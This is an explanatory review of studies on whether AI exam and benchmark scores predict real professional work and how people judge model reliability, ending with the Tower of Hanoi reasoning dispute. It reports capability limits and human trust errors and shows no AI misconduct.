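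Bean and colleagues then tested whether methods without human participants could have predicted the failures. They collected licensing exam questions on the topics of the ten scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results. The models scored higher than their users in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. A model could therefore do very well on questions about a condition and be of little help to someone who had it. Language models playing the patients got better results than the real participants, but the correlation between the two was also weak.

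Users with professional training can still have this problem. The researchers cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### When the system asks the questions

These models date from 2024 and mostly responded to whatever the participant chose to write. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that itself chooses what to ask and which tests to order. It does this by simulating a panel of medical experts (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The panel narrows down the diagnosis step by step, taking the cost of tests into account.

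On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time. General physicians working through the same kind of simulation were right 36 percent of the time with access to textbooks and internet search, and 22 percent without it. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

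This result is much stronger evidence of professional ability than an exam score. Exam questions usually supply the relevant facts, so candidates don't have to decide what to find out. The system did have to decide, and it did so well enough to beat licensed doctors by a wide margin. The result also weakens one explanation for the Oxford findings, that language models can't work out what to ask.

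The human comparison is fairer than it used to be. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes the 2025 version of the study. In it, 21 doctors working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues correctly diagnosed 19.9 percent of the journal's cases, compared with 85 percent for the system. The Stack asked whether the system was good only at rare diseases, and the emergency cases largely answer that question. They also reduce the concern about contamination, because they came from hospital admissions, while the journal publishes its cases with the diagnoses.

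One remaining objection is that the doctors in both versions were generalists, while a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. A bigger one is that the cases were still simulated. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned. In a simulation, a question about the patient's history gets a usable answer. The Oxford participants left out symptoms, misread advice and ignored good suggestions, and the Microsoft study does not show how its system would cope with that. The best way to find out would be to repeat the Oxford trial with a system that asks its own questions.

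### Tests built from finished work

A more direct way to measure professional ability is to give a model work that professionals have already done. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, takes this approach. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected projects from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, from finance and law to animation and brain imaging, and turned them into 1,490 tasks. They chose projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the benchmark was meant to check forecasts that AI agents would soon outperform people at almost all jobs.

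An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, in this case by operating a computer. It gets a description of the task, the input files and the necessary programs, and has up to five hours to produce the finished work. In most cases, software then compares the result with a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks include a condition that the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something.

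In the first results, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, earned full credit on 24 percent of the tasks. It passed 38 percent of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The same agent scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of shorter computer tasks, so even success at one kind of practical work poorly predicted success at another.

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and the researchers conclude that the main problem was a lack of specialized knowledge. Language models do very well on exams of professional knowledge, but the agents often wrote improvised scripts where an expert would have used the field's standard software. Textbooks and exams cover a profession's theory thoroughly, but much of the know-how of daily practice is never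 written down, so models have less to learn it from.

Scores have since risen quickly. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses a revised set of 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed the most, at 45.9 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 percent. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4 percent, so it earned an average of about 58 percent on the tasks it didn't pass. Much of that work might be useful to someone who could find and fix the errors.

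Other benchmarks of professional work give widely varying results. Snorkel AI lists several of them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax assignments that require them to search client records and notice problems the client overlooked.

| Benchmark | Work | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SnorkelLegal | Legal procedures based on evidence and authority | 46.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Projects from 55 fields | 45.9% |
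| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions from incomplete evidence | 30.5% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial analysis and compliance | 25.1% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Tax returns and advice | 10.8% |

These figures don't measure the share of each profession's work that AI can do. Benchmark designers look for tasks that are hard for current models, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. The scoring is also strict. On the tax benchmark, an agent has to satisfy 95 percent of the grading criteria to pass. Agents' Last Exam uses the work of the expert who contributed a project as the reference, so that expert passes automatically, but a second expert might well do something differently and fail.

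A model's score also depends on the software it runs in. On the spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8 percent of the tasks in Codex and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT score therefore understates what the model can do, much as GPT-4's score with a bare prompt understated its ability on the bar exam.

Strict scoring still reflects a standard of accuracy that professional work requires and exams do not. GPT-4 passed the bar exam while getting about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong, as many successful human candidates do, but a tax return with a quarter of its entries wrong is useless. People who pass with such a score do reliable work because they look things up, check their figures and ask a colleague when they are unsure. Exams don't test these habits, but employers can usually assume that a person who passes has them.

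So exam results have indicated reasonably well which model knows more, but they have been a poor guide to which jobs it can finish. They may have been most useful as an early sign of later abilities. About three years after GPT-4 scored 75 percent on a self-assessment program for doctors, a system built on language models was diagnosing simulated patients better than general physicians. In law and finance, the best agents of late 2026 still fail more than half of the realistic assignments in these tests, even though GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. An employer who interpreted that pass as they would a law graduate's would have expected GPT-4 itself to do such work.

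## How people predict where a model will succeed

People can try a model on the work they need done and learn where it fails, instead of relying on exam results. Several experiments have tested how people judge what else a model can do when they can use it or see a sample of its answers.

### The consulting experiment

The best known of these experiments took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The 758 participants were about 7 percent of the firm's consultants in non-managerial roles. A working paper came out that September, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

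About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, ranging from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. The other half used a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Everyone first did a similar assignment without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Consultants could improve their standing with supervisors by doing well, or lose a recognition that counted toward their bonus by doing poorly.

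| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

GPT-4 raised the quality of consultants' work on the shoe tasks by an average of 32 percent. The working paper reported more than 40 percent, a figure that summaries of the study still repeat. Consultants with GPT-4 also reached the last task about 25 percent sooner. Consultants who had done worse on the first assignment gained the most, but the better half gained too. Business students graded the work without knowing which consultants had used AI. Design students with footwear experience graded the same work and found slightly larger gains.

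GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the business case. Those who used it chose the right brand about 65 percent of the time, 19 percentage points less often than those who worked without it. (The "19% less likely" in the paper's abstract refers to percentage points; the relative drop is about 23 percent.) The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss those details when a consultant only pasted in the instructions and files.

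GPT-4 also made the mistakes harder to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even those that named the wrong brand. A manager who judged a recommendation by its argument would have had less reason to question a wrong one.

### What "jagged frontier" means

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe these results. The frontier separates tasks where AI helps people do better work from tasks where it makes their work worse, and tasks that look equally difficult to people can fall on either side. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, uses the phrase more broadly in *The Shape of AI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, to describe how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that don't match human intuitions about difficulty.

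The same task can fall on different sides of the frontier under the two meanings. A model that is bad at a task does no harm to someone who notices its errors and ignores its output, and a model that is worse than a person can still be useful for a first draft. In the original sense, the frontier depends on the user's judgment as well as on the model. Most people now use the phrase in the broader sense, for which the experiment provides less evidence.

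Dell'Acqua and colleagues pretested both assignments and revised them several times until GPT-4 did well on one and badly on the other. For the business case, they deliberately looked for a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would not. The experiment therefore can't show how much of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier. It also can't show how irregular the frontier is, because it included only one task outside it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They designed the two assignments to be about equally complex, but they graded one for quality and the other for a correct answer, so the scores can't confirm that the two were equally difficult.

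The experiment is better evidence about the consultants. They were working on familiar kinds of problems, they had good reasons to get the answer right, and most of them could have solved the case alone. Many still accepted GPT-4's recommendation of the wrong brand. Training in writing prompts did not make them more accurate, and those who received it may have done even worse, though the difference between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance.

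But nobody asked the consultants what they expected of GPT-4, and their use of it isn't enough to tell. The setting strongly encouraged them to use it, and nearly all did at least once, so some may have followed its answers despite doubting them. Others may have wanted to save effort, since they finished the case 18 to 30 percent faster with it.

### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people predict where a language model will succeed. Participants saw a question and estimated the chance that a model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the way people revise their estimates based on the answer they saw the "human generalization function". They collected 18,972 of these judgments,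 using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and economics to keeping track of soccer players who swap positions.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those pairs. As a result, the full collection contains far more changes of mind than a random sample would.

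People generalize selectively from a model's answers, much as they would from a person's, rather than taking one good answer as a sign that the model is good at everything. BERT predicts, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry will lower people's expectations for a question about metabolism. When given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time. A rule based only on whether the observed answer was right was correct 60 percent of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples, was correct 64 percent of the time.

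BERT also predicted that people would change their minds after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colors barely affects expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably lowers them, because people assume that anyone who fails an easy question can't answer a hard one.

These expectations matter because people decide what to use a model for. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, but a user gives each model the questions they think it can answer. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

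Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where the sum runs over all questions x. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to that model that are x. It depends on f because users ask different things of different models.

As a result, a better model can perform worse in use. Suppose that model 1 can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. Model 2 can answer everything that model 1 can, and more. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that model 1 is only good for arithmetic, so all the questions they give it are ones it can answer, and it scores 100 percent. The user also sees model 2 solve multivariable problems and trusts it with all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, model 2 scores

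1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.

The user is worse off with model 2 only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. With 100 questions in each subject, model 1 gives 100 right answers and leaves the user to answer the other 200 questions some other way. Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, model 1 is worth 100 and model 2 is worth 200 − 100c, which is less than 100 only if c is greater than 1.

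### Larger models when mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the real performance of eight models. For each question, they scored the expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the chance that people gave it of being right. Expecting success earns credit when the model is right, and expecting failure earns credit when it is wrong. The weight α is how much a mistake matters compared with a right answer. Someone with α = 99 should use a model only if they are at least 99 percent sure of its answer, because α/(1 + α) = 0.99. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so that perfect expectations would score 1. These are the results for four of the models:

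| Model | Use if 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

People's expectations fit GPT-4 best and the much weaker Alpaca worst when mistakes mattered no more than right answers, but the order reversed when mistakes mattered 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, and that more capable models can therefore do worse where mistakes matter a lot.

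The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The largest gap in the last column is 0.013, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain part of that gap. The expectations are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, rather than judgments by people who had used these models.

A bigger problem is that when α is large, the score roughly measures how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. Right answers hardly count, and dividing by the highest possible score cancels out the number of mistakes. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on the questions each got wrong. They were therefore about equally bad at anticipating the two models' mistakes, but GPT-4 made fewer, so a cautious user could easily have come to less harm with it.

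The individual failures are more convincing than the ranking. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question about income and spending, which raised people's expectations that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of the players in one soccer match but lost track in another described in almost the same words. A person who could do the first task in each pair could almost certainly do the second, so the inference is reasonable for a person, but it failed for the model.

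### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a simple explanation for such inferences. People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, which the researchers call human projection. They write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI as

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI),

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Someone with λ = 1 judges the task entirely by how hard people find it.

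Projection affects how much people learn from a single answer. Under the Rasch model, solving a problem is stronger evidence of high ability if the problem is hard, and failing one is stronger evidence of low ability if it is easy. Suppose a pupil is equally likely to have an ability of 0 or 2. Solving a problem of difficulty 2 raises the chance that the pupil's ability is 2 from 50 to 81 percent, while solving one of difficulty −2 raises it only to 53 percent. Failing the hard problem lowers the chance from 50 to 36 percent, and failing the easy one lowers it to 13 percent. This reasoning is sound for a teacher judging pupils, but it misleads when applied to a model for which different problems are difficult.

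Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests in mathematics. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many adults got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82 percent of the problems. It failed about one in five whether people found them easy or hard, a pattern that none of the human test takers showed.

In the main experiment, 911 people tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people made the same kind of estimate for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other, and participants could earn a small bonus for accurate estimates.

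People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. Their average estimate of 80 percent was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They expected a much steeper decline for a random person, from about 85 to 30 percent. The most optimistic tenth of those who judged a person gave estimates similar to those for ChatGPT, so people seem to have thought of ChatGPT as someone who is good at math.

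Participants also learned from ChatGPT's answers as the theory predicts. Each participant saw whether it had solved one problem and then reconsidered their estimate for another. The researchers estimate that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

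Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Someone who knows little about how a model works has to base their predictions on something, and the problem solvers they know best are people. How wrong those predictions are depends on the model. If the same problems were hard for the model and for people, projection would be a good way to learn about the model quickly.

### All or nothing

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI treats ability as a single quantity, so if AI beats people on hard problems, they expect it to beat people on easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that such a person will settle on using AI for everything or for nothing, even when the best choice is to split the work between AI and people.

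In one experiment, 117 participants each made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or an AI. After each decision, they saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Half the problems were at grade school level, where people solved 78 percent and the AI solved 66 percent. The rest were at high school level, where people solved 23 percent and the AI still solved 66 percent. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

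For about half of the participants, the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo. Its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as doing things. For the others, it was a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to a person. At the end, 34 percent of the people with Morgan gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of those with the black box. The best split was chosen by 55 percent of the people with Morgan and 73 percent of those with the black box.

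Factors other than projection probably also led people to give the AI every problem. The mistake only slightly lowered the average number of problems solved, from 14.4 out of 20 with the best split to 13.2. It was also hard to detect. If a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the people about three times in ten by luck alone. But luck affected both groups equally, so it can't explain why Morgan's group made the mistake more than twice as often.

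An earlier round with 309 people also found that participants with the black box were less likely to give it all the problems, but it did not find that they were more likely to choose the best split. Many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labeled the problems by school level in the later round. The evidence that the black box led to better decisions therefore comes only from the later round, which had fewer participants.

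### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a public chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey compares a parent's question with a collection of questions whose answers people have checked, and displays the answer to the closest match rather than writing a new one. When it picks the wrong match, the parent gets a sound answer to a different question.

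Some of these mistakes look more sensible than others. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install the seat, or a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily misread the question as being about installation. The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs of answers like these, given to parents who had asked the same thing. They kept five pairs in which other parents rated the answers equally useless but one mistake much more reasonable.

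The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents five conversations with a chatbot. The first three contained useful answers. In the last two, half of the participants saw reasonable mistakes and the others saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. Afterward, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second asked it a question.

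That last result comes from only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other, so it is much less certain than the result for choice of link. Dewey is also unusual among chatbots because people have checked all its answers, so a user can infer little about the quality of the others from an absurd match. If a model writes its own answers, an absurd one could come from a more general problem, and a user might be right to become suspicious.

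How human a mistake looked affected the consultants' and the parents' trust more than it should have, in opposite directions. Many consultants accepted GPT-4's mistaken analysis of the business case, which read like something a competent colleague might write. Parents lost trust in Dewey, which is mostly accurate, because its strangest answers were unlike anything a competent adviser would say.

### Confident explanations and human-like wording

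The probability that a model assigns to its answer could help users judge whether the answer is right, but they don't normally see it. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues (2025) compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation. People were generally too confident, and their judgments were worse than the model's probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations so that the confidence they expressed matched the model's probabilities, people became less overconfident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

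This suggests that part of the error comes from how models express themselves. Critics of the AI industry often argue more broadly that describing software as if it thinks and decides leads people to overestimate it. The experiment with Morgan seems to support them, but it changed the name, logo, typing effect and verbs all at once, so it can't show that the wording mattered. Calling something a black box also suggests that it is hard to predict, which may have made people more careful. That description did lower their initial expectations of the AI, although the difference between the groups remained when the researchers accounted for this.

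In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording alone. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests videos, into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society.

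The wording made little or no difference among the 718 people in the analysis who had read one of these versions. The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so reading a few articles could change some opinions.

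These results don't contradict the experiment with Morgan, because Hou and colleagues asked about general attitudes and never had participants predict which tasks a model would get right. The closest they came was asking whether AI would match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The question about teachers was the inconclusive one, and there was weak evidence that the wording affected people's answers to it when only the articles on language models were considered. With 13 measures, one such result could easily be due to chance.

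People had also been reading for years about AI that "thinks", so a few more pages may have done little to change their views. The study is good evidence that removing such words from an article won't quickly change what readers think of AI. Chatbots also hold conversations, apologize and say "I", regardless of how journalists write about them.

### Whether experience corrects expectations

Practice would be the simplest remedy, and the math experiment suggests that it can work. More than half of the people who had worked with Morgan ended up dividing the problems correctly, as did almost three quarters of those with the black box. By the end, people in the black box group who thought the AI was good at hard problems were no more likely than others to think it was good at easy ones.

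But that experiment made learning unusually easy. The researchers had labeled the problems, which were of only two kinds, and participants saw at once whether each answer was right. The consultants had no such feedback while they worked. In most offices, it might take years to find out whether a recommendation about which brand to invest in was right. People can't correct their expectations of a model if they never find out that its answers were wrong, and the consultants' wrong answers were unusually well written, which may have made the errors harder to notice.

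People also stop learning about a tool when they stop using it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, a person with a low opinion of AI can avoid it indefinitely, however good it is, because they see no evidence against that opinion while they aren't using it. The parents who lost interest in Dewey after two strange answers were in this position. Someone who trusts a model too much, by contrast, keeps seeing its work and may eventually notice its mistakes.

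Learning how well a model answers one kind of question may not help people predict how well it answers another. Vafa and colleagues found that most answers don't change people's expectations for other questions. Someone who has learned not to trust a model with citations may still trust it with tax rules, and may have to discover each weakness separately.

Models also change faster than users can learn about them. Mollick argues that they often improve suddenly, when developers fix a single weakness that was holding back many uses. His example is slide presentations, which chatbots used to build by writing code, with rather dull results. Once image models could reliably draw text, a chatbot could create each slide as a picture in almost any style. A user who had learned that chatbots make poor slides was now wrong. Even professional forecasters have had trouble predicting this kind of progress.

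All of these studies used models that are now old, and none was a reasoning model. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, the math study used GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the eight models that Vafa and colleagues compared. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably notice the interview details that GPT-4 missed, so repeating the consulting experiment would require a different business case.

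The findings about people may last longer, since they concern how people judge an unfamiliar problem solver. But most participants had little experience with language models in 2023, and no one seems to have repeated these experiments with current users and models. The errors may well have changed direction. Someone whose expectations date from GPT-3.5 is now likely to underestimate how well a model can handle a hard problem. Current models almost always get easy questions right, so people who start with one will have little reason to check its next answer.

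## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and failures caused by the test

In June 2025, researchers at Apple, some of whom had also worked on the altered school problems, published a study in which reasoning models failed on simple puzzles. Many readers assumed that anyone who fails an easy task cannot do a hard one, so they took these failures as proof that the models could not reason. Critics soon replied that the test itself had caused many of the failures.

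### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because puzzles can be made harder piece by piece without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a disk on a smaller one.

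To move n disks, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, and then the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1,

which works out to 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers trade places along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

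The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. It had to write out the full list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and in the Tower of Hanoi the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

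The models still failed at about the same size of Tower of Hanoi puzzle when the prompt included the recursive procedure above. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking, because carrying out a known procedure should take much less work than discovering one. They got the same result in Checker Jumping, but that is weaker evidence. The procedure they supplied there was a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had most of the work to do.

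*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, argued that even the latest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond their training data. A Guardian column had a headline about "puzzles a child can do". A child can play Tower of Hanoi with a few wooden disks, but the models had to write out 255 moves for eight disks without an error. The study tested no people, so we don't know how many adults could do that with only pencil and paper, but many would probably make a mistake.

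### Faults in the test

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. One of its objections concerns output length, since a move takes about 10 tokens to write down and Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. The last column of this table is a separate calculation that assumes a model gets each move right 99.7 percent of the time.

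| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 |

So the limit allows for 12 disks but not 13, which would take about 82,000 tokens. The original study tested more than 12 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those results.

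But length can't explain a failure at eight disks. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected this and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit. The corrected reply suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the failures. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and in the Apple data the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around the 40th or 50th of the 255 moves.

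The river-crossing puzzles had a more obvious mistake. Six or more pairs cannot cross under these rules in a boat that holds three, so the researchers had given models zero on puzzles with no solution. They dropped those sizes as well, and replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Apple study, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They compare the request to that of a student who wants to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand.

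Both points are reasonable. A model can recall a textbook program without working anything out, but someone who has the method learns little more by writing down 32,767 moves. The puzzle tests both finding a method and applying it many times without a mistake, and a low score does not show which ability is missing.

### Small errors in long lists

A model that is equally accurate on every move would still show a sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added, so the drop doesn't by itself show that reasoning suddenly fails. If each move is right with probability p, a list of L moves is right with probability p^L. Each extra disk roughly doubles L, which about squares the chance of success, so the last column of the table falls quickly.

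But compounding explains only part of the failure. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in any large puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before move 50.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Making a model larger did not solve this, but extended reasoning reduced it. Something similar may have happened in the Apple study, where models that failed on large puzzles often settled on a wrong attempt early and spent the rest of their reasoning on it.

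### What still failed after the corrections

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and corrected both faults. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from where the last answer had ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

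The results for river crossings were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Those are two of the solvable sizes in the Apple study, so some of the failures there came from puzzles that are unusually hard for their length. Length is also an unlikely cause of the trouble with eight disks, since the same model could list 200 correct crossings.

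Models may also fail because they have to remember where the disks are. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed this obstacle with software that reported the position after every move and blocked illegal ones. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, because they got stuck in loops. The researchers suggest that a complete list may be easier because models can partly recall it from training. They ran each test only once, so the comparison is rough.

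A different arrangement removed the failures altogether. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a small model without extended reasoning for one move at a time and threw out answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. It kept asking until one move was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the right move wins with probability

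p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99 percent of the time. Without voting, a model with that accuracy would make its first error after about 100 moves on average. The researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, so their result doesn't show whether the model could have made the plan it carried out.

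Voting works only if the right move is the most common answer. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for two of the puzzles and had them make each move separately. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8 percent of the time. In larger games of Checker Jumping, it almost never made mistakes on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, and adding votes on those moves only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. GPT-5.2 had the same problem in still larger games, and different models mostly had trouble with different moves.

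Having the model plan eight moves ahead before choosing one removed many of these errors. With 13 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles this way and none when it chose each move in isolation. GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent with 17 of each color, a puzzle that takes 323 moves. In the Apple study, reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed at four of each color, or 24 moves, but those models were not given the strategy or any of this help.

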